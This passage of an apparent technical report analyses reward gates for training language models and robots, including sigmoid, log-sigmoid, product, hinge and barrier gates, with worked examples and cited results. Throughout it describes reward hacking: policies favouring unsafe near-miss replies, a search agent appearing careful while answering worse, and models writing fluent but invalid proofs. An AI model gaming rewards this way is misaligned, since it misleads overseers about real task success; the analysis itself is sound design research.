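Combining the two extends the reach further. With a spread of 0.1 and $k = 20$, the reach is about 0.35. A policy with a mean of 0.2, which previously slid away from the veto, now climbs because the upward pull of about 0.24 exceeds the cost of 0.1. With $k = 100$, the pull is only about 0.05, and the policy still slides away. A soft gate therefore helps a stalled policy only if the gate is wide compared with the policy's spread.

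A soft gate helps by giving failing outputs different rewards. Suppose two outputs score 0.30 and 0.40. Under a veto, both receive zero before the cost, and the lower-scoring one is ahead by 0.01 after it. With $k = 20$, their rewards after the cost are −0.012 and 0.079, so training favours the higher-scoring one. With $k = 100$, the lower-scoring one is ahead, as under the veto. A staircase with many small steps would work about as well, because the gate doesn't need to be smooth.

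### When leakage changes what the policy learns

Leakage is most harmful when a failing output has a much higher gated reward than the passing alternatives. Suppose a detailed but unsafe reply has a gating score of 0.45 and a gated reward of 0.9, while a bare refusal has a gating score of 0.9 and a gated reward of 0.1. With $k = 20$, the unsafe reply earns 0.24 and the refusal earns 0.10, so training favours the unsafe reply. With $k = 100$, the unsafe reply earns only 0.006.

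Whether a soft gate favors near misses over real attempts also depends on how reliably the policy can pass the threshold. Suppose the policy can produce a near miss every time, and the gate gives near misses 12% of the gated reward. If a real attempt succeeds 5% of the time and otherwise gets no reward, near misses have the higher average reward. Once attempts succeed 20% of the time, real attempts do. Leakage is therefore most likely to steer a policy toward near misses early in training, when the reward signal below the threshold is also most useful.

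*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) calculates a similar tipping point for a weighted sum of a main reward and an auxiliary reward that a policy can earn without earning the main one. Under GRPO, training settled on the intended behaviour only if the main reward outweighed the auxiliary one by a minimum factor, which ranged from 1.1 to 3.9. This minimum was larger when the intended behaviour was less reliable, and it roughly followed the point where both behaviours have the same expected reward.

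### Log-sigmoid rewards

Taking the logarithm of the sigmoid removes the limit on reach. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, proposed this transformation for reward models trained on pairs of replies:

$$u = \log \text{sigmoid}(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score for a reply, and $r_{\text{ref}}$ is its score for a reference reply that is good enough. The sigmoid is the estimated probability that a person would prefer the new reply to the reference. Subtracting $r_{\text{ref}}$ cancels the arbitrary constant in reward-model scores.

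$u$ rises by one point for each point of $r$ well below the reference and is almost flat well above it. In the running example, replacing the sigmoid gate with its logarithm leaves the resting margin at 0.26 for $k = 20$ and 0.07 for $k = 100$, but the slope no longer shrinks toward zero below the cutoff. At a score of 0.2 with $k = 20$, the slope is about 20, compared with 0.05 for the plain sigmoid.

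The drawback is that bad outputs can get very large negative rewards. With $k = 100$, an output that scores 0.1 gets −40, and one such output in a hundred lowers the average reward by 0.4. Under GRPO, it would also inflate its group's standard deviation, which would shrink the differences between the other outputs' advantages.

The logarithm also means that adding several transformed rewards multiplies the underlying probabilities, because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product. If people judge each quality of a given reply independently, the sum is the log-probability that the reply is good in every respect, so it behaves like a logical AND.

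Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two replies. The first has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two qualities. The second has a 45% chance on one and a 99% chance on the other. Adding the raw scores gives both replies the same total, because the second reply's high score on one quality offsets its low score on the other. The first reply is 1.8 times as likely to beat the reference on both qualities (0.81 against 0.45), and after the transformation, training with a KL weight of 1 favours it by that factor.

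The flattening of the transformed score at the top also matters. Suppose one reply beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time, a difference a reader would hardly notice. With the same KL weight, the raw score multiplies the second reply's probability relative to the first by ten, while the transformed score multiplies it by only 1.01.

The experiments used a small PaLM 2 model with separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. The reference for harmlessness was a canned refusal such as "I can't answer that", and the reference for helpfulness was the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on the prompt. Training on either transformed reward alone beat training on the raw reward at every distance from the starting model. The policy also relied less on formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional, two shortcuts that raised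 the raw scores.

For the combined goal, summing the transformed rewards beat the best weighted sum of raw rewards. This was also true when the researchers skipped training and picked the best of up to 191 sampled replies. Reward hacking is limited in this setting, so the result supports the AND effect more directly than the training runs do.

The reference was essential. Applying the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of zero made results worse than using the raw reward, and subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid made no difference. A reference that is too low flattens the reward before the policy has improved much, while one that is too high keeps the policy on the straight part of the curve, where the transformation has no effect.

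### Bounded sigmoid rewards

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) omits the logarithm and uses $\text{sigmoid}(r - r_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward. In this report's terms, this is a sigmoid gate with a gated reward of 1, a steepness of 1 and a separate cutoff for each prompt. The reference replies come from the starting model, so the policy begins near the cutoff, where the slope is steepest. As the policy improves, further increases in score add less and less reward.

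The experiments used several versions of the reward to train Gemma2-2B, a small language model. Another language model then compared the trained models' replies with those of the starting model. A win rate of 50% would mean no change. The comparison corrects for length because judges tend to prefer longer replies.

| Reward | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running average | 0.0% |
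| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% |

The raw score kept rising while the replies became almost worthless. Clipping didn't help, probably because its limits rise with the running average of the policy's scores. Rescaling to a fixed range did nearly as well as the sigmoid. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from a fixed upper limit.

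The log-sigmoid did worse than the plain sigmoid but still far better than the raw reward, so the result contradicts Wang and colleagues less than it might seem to. The log-sigmoid differs from the plain sigmoid in having no lower limit, and it also used a higher reference, the 85th percentile. The comparison doesn't show which difference made it worse.

One variant, with a steepness of 3 and its centre three points above the starting model's typical score, is close to a gate with a badly placed cutoff. At the start of training, the sigmoid's slope was about 0.0004, roughly 2,000 times smaller than at its centre. The policy improved slowly at first, then began hacking the reward after it had passed through the steep part. A soft gate can therefore still have the flat region that makes vetoes hard to learn from, and crossing that region doesn't prevent later exploitation.

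Later experiments limit how far these findings apply to gates in current training. The sigmoid made less difference under GRPO than under older methods that use a critic, a second network that predicts the reward. Fu and colleagues think the bounded reward helps mainly by keeping the critic stable, and GRPO has no critic. The sigmoid also did little to improve the best policy saved during training. It mainly delayed the policy's deterioration, which gave developers more time to stop training.

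### Products of several scores

When a gate has several criteria, developers can multiply the criteria's scores instead of giving each one its own cutoff. A geometric mean, the $m$-th root of the product of $m$ scores, keeps the result on the same scale as the scores. They can also use a soft minimum, a smooth approximation to the lowest score.

*C-MORAL* (2026), which trains language models to improve several properties of a molecule at once, compares the slopes of the geometric mean and the soft minimum. If three criteria score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, a small improvement to the weakest raises the geometric mean twice as much as the same improvement to the middle one and three times as much as the same improvement to the strongest. Under a soft minimum with a steepness of 10, the weakest criterion accounts for 95% of the total slope and the strongest for only 0.2%. The soft minimum therefore behaves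 more like a strict gate, but it barely rewards progress on any criterion except the weakest.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, use a smoothed geometric mean to train a model that answers search queries on the Chinese social platform RedNote. Their "bottom-line" criteria cover factual grounding, basic quality and format. If $s_1, \dots, s_m$ are the scores on these criteria, from 0 to 1, the gate is

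$$B = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} \frac{s_i + \delta}{1+\delta}\right)^{1/m}$$

and the reward is $B$ times a weighted average of scores for qualities such as richness and conciseness. The small constant $\delta$, set to 0.01, avoids taking the logarithm of zero and limits how sharply the gate responds to scores near zero.

The gate suppresses the reward much less than the paper describes when a criterion is near zero, because the $m$-th root dilutes each failure. If one criterion scores 0 and the rest are perfect, the gate still gives 21% of the reward with three criteria and 46% with six, whereas a plain product with the same $\delta$ would give 1%. With six criteria, raising the failed score from 0 to 0.1 increases the reward from 46% to 69%, which is about 42% of the gain available from raising that score to 1.

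A reply that completely fails one of six criteria can therefore earn a higher reward than one that meets all six. If the first has a usefulness score of 0.9 and the second has 0.4, their rewards are 0.42 and 0.40. Adding more criteria makes this easier, although a developer would expect more safeguards to make it harder.

Wu and colleagues compared their gate with a weighted sum of the same scores, both under GRPO.

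| Average score | Starting model | Weighted sum | Smoothed gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual grounding | 0.918 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| Basic answer quality | 0.968 | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| Format | 0.970 | 0.973 | 0.993 |
| Understanding the query | 0.917 | 0.964 | 0.996 |
| Use of evidence | 0.581 | 0.586 | 0.709 |
| Richness | 0.922 | 0.974 | 0.983 |
| Usability | 0.794 | 0.860 | 0.910 |

The gate did better than the weighted sum on six of the seven groups of criteria. The weighted sum's final averages were above the starting model's on all three bottom-line groups, although the paper says it sacrificed bottom-line criteria for usefulness. The larger differences between the gate and the weighted sum were in the use of evidence and in usability, which are outside the gate.

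These numbers come from the same scoring system that trained the policies, so they could overstate the real improvement. Human experts also preferred the gated model when they compared replies to 1,000 queries without knowing which model wrote them. In a live test on RedNote, users repeated their searches 2.8% less often, but that test compared the gated model with the starting model, so it doesn't isolate the gate's effect. The results support multiplying over adding, but Wu and colleagues did not test a hard gate, so they don't show whether the softness helped.

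### A smooth correctness gate in a search agent

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports success with a soft gate in the reward for a 4-billion-parameter agent that answers questions by searching a text collection. The gate uses the F1 score, which measures the word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, and is 0 if they share no words and 1 if they match. The other reward terms favour answers grounded in the retrieved text and penalise excessive searches, repeated queries and malformed commands.

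Verma first added all the terms together. By step 1,000 the training reward had reached about 0.50, while the share of exactly correct answers had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. The agent had learned to look like a careful searcher without being right. Verma then changed the reward to

$$r = F_1 + F_1 \cdot \text{sigmoid}(F_1) \cdot (\text{other terms})$$

The gate is 0 at an F1 of 0, 0.31 at 0.5 and 0.73 at 1. Over this range it stays within about 0.055 of a straight line between its endpoints and has no cutoff around which it rises sharply, although Verma compares it to the SiLU function used inside neural networks. In practice it is close to multiplying the other terms by F1, so it belongs more with the product gates than with the sigmoid gate described above.

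The policy gradient doesn't differentiate the reward, so Verma's argument that a smooth gate keeps the reward differentiable can't explain a benefit here. F1 does, however, give different failures different scores. In one example from the book's logs, the agent named the correct city in a full sentence, which earned an F1 of 0.31 and an exact-match score of 0. An exact-match veto would treat that answer like a wild guess, while the F1 gate opens to about 0.18.

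Verma's experiments support using a gate. Removing the gate made the agent worse, and giving it a constant weight made the agent worse still. Training on F1 alone collapsed after about 600 steps, with the agent making far too many searches. The experiments don't test the gate's shape, because none of them replaced the smooth gate with a 0/1 version while keeping everything else the same.

If the penalties are inside the gate, an F1 of 0 blocks them along with the bonuses, so an agent that is going to be wrong anyway can search as much as it likes without penalty. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same effect in simulated four-legged robots with arms. The paper's training method scales down the reward when the robot breaks a safety limit, which also scales down any penalties in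 the reward.

To solve this, they rewrite each penalty as a bounded reward that is never negative. For example, instead of losing up to one point for wasted power, the robot earns up to one point for saving it. A violation then always reduces what the robot earns. In a later chapter on web agents, Verma instead keeps penalties outside the gate, so the agent loses points for unsafe actions, bad formatting and loops even when the task fails.

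### A soft gate that made results worse

*H²R*, the mathematical reasoning method whose veto was described earlier, found the opposite when it softened its gate. A language model judges whether each proof is correct and gives the proof's reasoning a process score from 1 to 5. The soft version allowed incorrect proofs to earn a reward above zero, and a third version added the correctness and process scores.

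| Gate | Accuracy | Share of wrong answers with a process score of 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 45.65% | 0% |
| Soft | 41.30% | 18.7% |
| None | 39.13% | 34.2% |

The main difference from Verma's gate is that *H²R*'s soft version can reward a completely invalid proof for reading well. Many of the problems state the claim to be proved, so a model can copy the conclusion and write plausible steps above it. In Verma's agent, an answer that shares no words with the correct one has an F1 of 0 and earns nothing, however well the agent searched.

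The two methods also grade failures by different measures, F1 and a process score. A higher F1 usually means that the answer is closer to the correct one, so increasing it tends to lead towards passing, whereas a higher process score can just mean that a wrong proof is more fluent. Verma's gate also has some leakage. For example, if the correct answer is "Adam Smith", the wrong answer "John Smith" has an F1 of 0.5.

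*H²R*'s training settings would make even slight leakage harmful. It uses GRPO with only two replies per problem, so the better reply gets an advantage of 1 and the worse −1, however small the difference between their rewards. At an accuracy of 30%, both replies are wrong in 49% of pairs. A hard gate provides no learning signal from those pairs. A soft gate that lets process scores add to the reward of wrong replies pushes the policy at full strength towards the wrong proof with the higher process score, unless the two scores tie.

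The accuracy figures are only weak evidence for this explanation. The hard and soft gates differ by two problems on a 46-problem test set, and three runs of the paper's baseline with identical settings varied by chance from 24% to 35%.

The 0% hacking rate for the hard gate probably counts wrong answers that earned a reward for their process score, which a hard gate rules out by definition. If so, it doesn't measure whether the policy stopped writing polished but invalid proofs. The paper reports an average process score of 3.89 over all test replies for the hard gate. If 45.65% of replies were correct and every wrong one scored 2 or less, the average could be at most 3.37, so some wrong replies seem to have scored above 2.

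The two cases favour a soft gate that gives no reward for a complete failure and scores partial failures on a measure close to the real goal. They don't show that soft gates are better or worse than hard ones in general.

### Sharpening the gate during training

A developer can try to get both reach and low leakage by starting with a soft gate and making it steeper as the policy improves. In the running example, a policy with a spread of 0.1 would raise its mean from 0.2 to about 0.85 with $k = 20$. Raising $k$ to 100 then would cut the reward for an output 0.1 below the cutoff from 12% of the full amount to almost nothing, and the mean would settle at about 0.78. If the developer raised $k$ while the mean was still near 0.2, the pull would fall below the cost and the mean would drop again.

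Verma recommends a schedule like this for web agents, with a graded gate while the agent almost never succeeds and a 0/1 gate once it sometimes does. This is advice rather than the result of an experiment. Robotics researchers use similar schedules for rewards that measure how closely a robot follows a target. *Make Tracking Easy* (2026) narrows the tolerance of its reward at a constant rate over training, so that a humanoid robot first learns the rough shape of a movement and then its details. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues instead narrow the tolerance as the robot's error shrinks.

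Tying the steepness $k$ to performance suits a gate better than a fixed schedule, because the danger is that the gate sharpens before the policy is within reach of the threshold. For instance, a developer could raise $k$ only when the pass rate has risen. But the robot rewards offer no evidence on how quickly a gate's leakage needs to fall, because they include no gated reward that a failing output could collect.

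Sharpening also reduces the margin, especially for a policy whose outputs vary little. A deterministic policy settles 0.26 above the cutoff at $k = 20$ but only 0.07 above it at $k = 100$. The sharper gate gives failures almost no reward, but a small overestimate by the gating model is enough to turn a failure into a pass.

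## Hinge penalties and barriers

With a sigmoid gate, the reward a policy gains from a small improvement shrinks as its scores fall further below the cutoff. A hinge penalty subtracts an amount proportional to the shortfall, so the gain stays the same however far below the cutoff the scores are. A barrier penalises passing outputs, and the penalty grows as they approach the cutoff. Hinge penalties and barriers both come from constrained optimization, where the aim is usually to keep an average within a limit, so they behave differently when developers use them to gate single outputs.

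### The hinge penalty

A hinge pays every output its gated reward, then subtracts a penalty if the gating score is below the cutoff:

$$r = h - \lambda\,\max(0,\ \tau - s)$$

The weight $\lambda$ is the reward lost per unit of shortfall. The reward no longer jumps at the cutoff and only changes slope there, so the notch becomes a kink. If the gated reward stays the same, crossing the cutoff never lowers the total, even when $h$ is negative. A hinge therefore avoids both the veto's problem with negative rewards and the reversed jump for unhelpful replies under the Llama 2 rule.

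If a hinge replaces the veto in the running example, raising the mean score slightly reduces the penalty on failing outputs and does nothing for passing ones. The gain is $\lambda$ times the share of outputs that fail, and at the best mean it equals the cost, $c = 0.1$:

$$\text{share of outputs below } \tau = \frac{c}{\lambda}$$

| Weight $\lambda$ | Share failing | Mean score at a spread of 0.1 | Mean score at a spread of 0.01 |
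|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.63 | 0.513 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.73 | 0.523 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.81 | 0.531 |

A hinge therefore sets a failure rate that does not depend on the policy's spread. Under the veto, a policy whose spread fell from 0.1 to 0.01 would fail about a tenth as often. Under a hinge with $\lambda = 1$, it would still fail 10% of the time, although its average failing output would miss by 0.005 instead of 0.047. A hinge is fine if a near miss does little harm, but not if the cutoff marks a real boundary.

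The hinge pulls strongly even when the policy scores far below the threshold. At a mean score of 0.2, a hinge with $\lambda = 1$ has a pull of about 1.0, which is ten times the cost $c$, compared with 0.044 for the veto. The policy climbs from any starting point as long as $\lambda$ is larger than $c$.

The drawback of a hinge penalty is leakage, because a failing output keeps its gated reward and loses only the penalty. The detailed but unsafe reply from the previous section had a gating score of 0.45 and a gated reward of 0.9, while the bare refusal had a gated reward of 0.1. With $\lambda = 10$, the unsafe reply earns 0.40, which is still more than the refusal. The weight would have to exceed 16 for the refusal to earn more, or 80 if the unsafe reply had a gating score of 0.49. For any finite weight, an unsafe reply with the same gated reward would still earn more than the refusal if it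 missed the threshold by a small enough amount.

Developers can add a margin by moving the hinge from $\tau$ to $\tau + m$. With $\lambda = 1$ and $m = 0.1$, the mean settles at 0.73 and about 1.1% of outputs miss the real cutoff, $\tau$. Keeping the hinge at $\tau$ and setting $\lambda = 10$ gives almost the same result. But if the spread of the policy's outputs shrinks to 0.01, the policy with the moved hinge has a mean of 0.61 and practically never fails, while the one with the larger weight still fails 1% of the time.

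GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the failure rate depend less on $\lambda$, because it magnifies the cost in groups where every output passes and cancels most of $\lambda$ in groups with failures. Beyond some point, increasing $\lambda$ no longer reduces failures.

### A length limit with a hinge

The most familiar hinge in language-model training is probably the length penalty in *DAPO*. Developers have to cut off answers at some maximum length during training, and they often give a cut-off answer a bad reward. This adds noise, because sound reasoning that runs too long can get the same reward as wrong reasoning.

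*DAPO* limits answers to 20,480 tokens and penalizes length beyond a hinge at 16,384. The penalty rises linearly to 1 at the limit, so the policy starts losing reward before its answers are cut off. Without the penalty, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens earns 0.5. Adding this penalty raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition from 38% to 41%. An earlier change, leaving cut-off answers out of the update, had raised accuracy from 30% to 36%. Removing the noisy penalty on those answers therefore helped more than adding the smooth one, although the order of the changes could have affected both gains.

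Later work uses the same penalty shape. *ReSPO* (2026) starts the penalty at 4,096 tokens, with a maximum of 8,192, and applies it to wrong answers too, so a long wrong answer can receive a reward of −2. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) measures an agent's spending relative to each task's budget, so one formula covers any budget and any unit of cost. Its task reward runs from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1, so it halves the penalty to keep the same ratio between the two. The penalty starts at the budget, with no warning zone, so a small overspend lowers the reward only slightly.

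### Choosing the weight

If a policy's outputs don't vary, a hinge penalty with any weight above $c$ makes the policy settle exactly at the cutoff. A squared penalty, $\frac{\kappa}{2}\max(0, \tau - s)^2$, doesn't, because its slope vanishes at the cutoff. The policy settles $c/\kappa$ below the cutoff (0.01 below at $\kappa = 10$), and this gap closes only as $\kappa$ goes to infinity. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) relies on this property of the hinge, called exactness, to replace a constrained problem with an unconstrained one that has a finite penalty.

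Developers rarely know $c$, the reward that a policy gives up for each unit of safety, which makes the penalty weight hard to set. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) notes that too small a weight leaves lasting violations, while a large one can make the policy overcautious.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* offers a bound that doesn't depend on $c$. It applies a fixed hinge to a language model's average harm and proves that the average exceeds its limit by at most $\epsilon$ if

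$$\lambda \ge \frac{R_{\max}}{\epsilon}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The reasoning is short. A policy that meets the limit pays no penalty, so breaking the limit is worthwhile only if the extra reward covers the penalty. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the extra reward is at most 1, and a weight of 100 keeps the excess to 0.01. If rewards can be as low as $-R_{\max}$, which the theorem allows, the extra reward can be twice as large and the weight would have to double. In practice the method uses a moderate fixed weight chosen without reference to $R_{\max}$, so the guarantee doesn't cover the trained models.

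### Lagrange multipliers and oscillation

Training can also adjust the weight as it goes, which is what a Lagrange multiplier does. After each policy update, $\lambda$ rises if the average cost is above the limit $d$ and falls if it is below:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\text{average cost} - d)\big)$$

The weight $\lambda$ then reaches a suitable value on its own, but it tends to get there late. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that $\lambda$ is a running total of past violations. It keeps rising while the policy is over the limit, so it peaks just as the policy gets back to the limit. The policy then overshoots into the safe region, where $\lambda$ finally starts to fall.

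In the running example, suppose the multiplier $\lambda$ acts on the average score $s$, which should be at least $\tau = 0.5$, and both updates take very small steps of equal size. The score then moves at a rate of $\lambda - c$, and $\lambda$ moves at a rate of $\tau - s$. These are the equations of a pendulum without friction. If the score starts at 0.6 and $\lambda$ at 0.1, the score swings between 0.4 and 0.6 forever, while $\lambda$ swings between 0 and 0.2, a quarter of a cycle out of step with the score.

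Stooke and colleagues observed the same quarter-cycle lag in a simulated robot. In most real problems, curvature in the reward and the cost damps the swings somewhat, but the running example has no damping because both are straight lines. Stooke and colleagues add damping by making the weight respond to the current violation and to how fast the cost is changing, as well as to the running total. In their robot task, this damped the swings and greatly reduced violations.

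For a robot learning in the real world, each swing past the limit could cause damage. A language model's unsafe replies during training usually reach nobody, but the developer may stop training while the policy is past the limit and release it in that state. In *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025) argue for methods that return a safe policy whenever training stops, which ordinary multiplier methods do not guarantee.

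### Compensation between prompts

Another weakness, even of a perfectly steady multiplier, is that it gives a bonus to replies far inside the limit. It subtracts $\lambda$ times the cost from every reply's reward, even when the cost is negative. In the earlier two-prompt example, with costs of −10 and 5, the safe reply gains $10\lambda$ and the unsafe one loses $5\lambda$.

A hinge prevents replies below the limit from offsetting replies above it only if it applies to each reply before averaging. If one reply is 10 below the limit and another is 5 above, the average excess is then $(0 + 5)/2 = 2.5$, and the policy is penalized. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* averages first, which gives $(-10 + 5)/2 = -2.5$, so the hinge penalty is zero.

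Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), the method that Peng and colleagues propose, puts the hinge on each reply. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y) - \lambda \max(0,\ C(x,y))\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $R$ is the helpfulness score and $C$ is the harm score, with zero as the limit. Each batch is split in two. Safe replies contribute only their helpfulness to the update. Unsafe replies contribute helpfulness minus $\lambda$ times harm, divided by $1 + \lambda$ to keep the two halves on the same scale. As $\lambda$ rises from 1 to 9, the weight on harm in the unsafe half rises from 50% to 90%.

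Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$ never falls. It grows by an amount proportional to the average excess until it reaches a preset cap. This stops the weight from cycling up and down, but bad behaviour early in training permanently increases the penalty. Peng and colleagues prove that the uncapped problem is equivalent to requiring every reply to be safe. With the cap, RePO ends up as a hinge with a fixed weight, which can leave some failures uncorrected.

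The experiments compared RePO with Safe RLHF, the multiplier method from Dai and colleagues, in training Alpaca-7B and Llama 3.2-3B. The harm model scored one set of test replies, and GPT-4 judged another.

| Model and training | Change in helpfulness | Average harm score | Safe, by the harm model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
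| RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, before | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

In the Safe RLHF rows, safe replies compensate for unsafe ones in the average harm score. On Llama 3.2-3B, the average is almost seven points inside the limit, yet 23% of replies are unsafe. On Alpaca-7B, the two methods have similar averages, but Safe RLHF produces more than twice as many unsafe replies.

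The comparison does not fully isolate the hinge's effect, although Peng and colleagues treat it as a test of the hinge alone. For Alpaca-7B, they used a Safe RLHF model that others had trained and released. In both cases, RePO's weight could only rise, which would favour safety even without a hinge. The harm model's scores also come from the same family as those RePO trained against. GPT-4's judgements are more independent and rank the methods in the same order, so RePO's advantage is probably real, but it is unclear how much of it comes from the hinge.

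*Certifiable Safe RLHF* objects that limits on every reply make training focus on the worst violation. This objection applies less to RePO than to a strict constraint, because RePO averages the amounts by which replies exceed the limit. One reply far over the limit has a large effect on a batch's update but doesn't determine all of it.

### Logarithmic barriers

A hinge does nothing until an output fails. A logarithmic barrier acts earlier, by adding this term to the reward:

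$$\frac{1}{t}\log(s - \tau)$$

The term falls towards minus infinity as the score approaches the cutoff from above. Its slope is $1/(t(s-\tau))$, so a policy without spread settles where this equals the cost, at a margin of

$$\frac{1}{t\,c}$$

With $c = 0.1$, the margin is 0.1 at $t = 100$ and 0.01 at $t = 1{,}000$. A larger $t$ weakens the barrier's push at any given distance, so the policy settles closer to the cutoff.

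The barrier's logarithm is undefined below the cutoff, so a policy that starts there gets no signal. If scores vary, some outputs will almost always fall below the cutoff, which makes the barrier's average over individual outputs undefined too. Researchers therefore apply the barrier to the average score and start from a policy that already meets the limit.

Liu, Ding and Liu (2019) brought this idea from classical optimization into reinforcement learning in *IPO*. Their method, interior-point policy optimization, applies the barrier to the margin between the limit and the average cost. They prove that the reward lost to the barrier is at most the number of constraints divided by $t$. In the running example, the margin of 0.1 reduces the reward by $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$, which is exactly $1/t$. The barrier also acts as a multiplier on the cost, equal to $1/(t \times \text{margin})$, which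 grows as the margin shrinks and needs no separate update.

In one test, a simulated robot collected apples and avoided bombs, with a limit of one bomb per round on average. The limit was so loose that it hardly affected the reward. Constrained policy optimization ended at about one bomb per round, slightly worse than the untrained robot's 0.8. The barrier method ended at about 0.25 with almost the same reward. This fits the formula for the margin, because when avoiding bombs barely reduces the reward, $c$ is small and the margin is wide.

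A barrier on the mean gating score constrains only the mean, so individual outputs can still fall below the cutoff. In the running example, the mean settles at 0.6, and with a spread of 0.1, 16% of outputs are below the cutoff. If a developer put the barrier on the failure rate instead, with a limit of 5% and $t = 100$, the mean would settle at 0.72 and 1.4% of outputs would fail. But the policy would have to fail less than 5% of the time before training began, and a stalled policy fails far more often than that.

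### Rewarding a margin

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, combine the hinge's signal outside the limit with a reward for staying inside it. If $x$ is the average cost minus the limit, their penalty is $\eta$ times

$$\begin{cases} x & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ \alpha\,(e^{x/\alpha} - 1) & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

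Outside the limit, this is an ordinary hinge penalty. Inside, it becomes a bonus that grows more and more slowly with distance from the limit and never exceeds $\eta\alpha$. The slopes on the two sides match at the limit, so there is no kink. The cap on the bonus is meant to stop the policy from earning ever more reward by being overcautious.

In the running example, the resting margin for a policy without spread is $\alpha \ln(\eta/c)$, or 0.23 with $\eta = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. Hazra and colleagues state a theorem that their penalty has the same solutions as the constrained problem whenever $\eta$ is large enough. The example contradicts this because the constrained solution is exactly at the cutoff. Their second theorem allows for this kind of error.

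The tests used Safety Gymnasium, where robots had to reach goals or buttons while avoiding hazards, with a cost limit of 25 per episode. The reported curves show that with $\alpha = 0.1$, rewards matched or beat those of other methods, but the policy often broke the limit. The formula suggests that this happened because the margin was too small to absorb ordinary variation around 25. Even if $\eta$ were 200 times the weight needed to hold the policy at the limit, the margin would be only about half a unit of cost. On two simulated running tasks, raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced violations and lowered rewards.

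Belouadah and colleagues report results on the same benchmark. Their method, CSPO, keeps a Lagrange multiplier but adds a correction while the policy is over the cost limit, with smaller steps where the cost changes steeply. The table shows reward and cost near the end of training, averaged over five runs, for the four navigation tasks, again with a cost limit of 25.

| Task | Lagrange multiplier: reward, cost | Barrier: reward, cost | CSPO: reward, cost |
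|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 21.8, 22.0 | 23.4, 27.5 | 23.8, 23.7 |
| CarGoal | 27.7, 26.8 | 27.4, 27.1 | 27.1, 24.0 |
| PointButton | 9.1, 24.1 | 7.9, 28.6 | 10.2, 24.4 |
| CarButton | 0.5, 25.8 | 1.1, 34.7 | 0.7, 23.4 |

The barrier method ended above the limit in eight of the nine tasks compared, the plain multiplier in four and CSPO in none. Belouadah and colleagues chose CSPO's settings separately for running and navigation tasks, which may have helped it.

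The barrier's result is the surprising one because a barrier should, in theory, keep the policy within the limit, and Liu and colleagues found that it did in their own, different tasks. Stooke and colleagues had warned that randomly initialised policies may start outside the limit and that noisy cost estimates can hide a violation. Either problem could explain the difference. Both apply to a gate when its policy starts out failing and its gating model is noisy.

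### The four gates compared

The table shows each gate applied to the running example, which has a gated reward of 1 and a deduction of 0.1 per unit of score. The barrier acts on the mean score, while the other gates act on individual outputs.

| Gate | Signal below the cutoff | Resting margin, no spread | Resting margin, spread 0.1 | Share of reward paid 0.05 below the cutoff | Typical failure |
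|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (veto) | Almost none far below | 0 | 0.27 | 0% | Learning stalls, or the margin shrinks with the spread |
| Sigmoid, $k = 20$ | Fades with distance | 0.26 | 0.35 | 27% | Near misses with a high gated reward beat safe outputs |
| Hinge, $\lambda = 10$ | Constant | 0 | 0.23 | 50% | A fixed share of outputs keeps failing |
| Barrier, $t = 100$ | Undefined | 0.1 | 0.1 | Undefined | Training starts or strays outside the limit |

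## Why the gating model errs most where policies gather

A gating model's mistakes matter most near the cutoff, where a small error can turn a failure into a pass. Its error rate is also higher among passing outputs than overall, because overrated outputs are more likely to pass. A policy whose outputs score close to the cutoff faces both problems. Moving away from the cutoff helps only where the gating model is accurate on high-scoring outputs, which is sometimes not the case.

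### The cutoff and the decision boundary

A gate's cutoff can be set at any score, including one away from the gating model's decision boundary, where the model rates an output as equally likely to be good or bad. For a classifier that gives the probability that a reply is safe, that boundary is 0.5. *VLAW* (2026), a method for training robots, uses a vision-language model to judge videos of a robot's attempts. Asking the model for a plain yes or no let through too many failures, so *VLAW* counts an attempt as a success only if the probability of "yes" is above 0.8. This greatly reduced false acceptances on 40 hand-labelled attempts.

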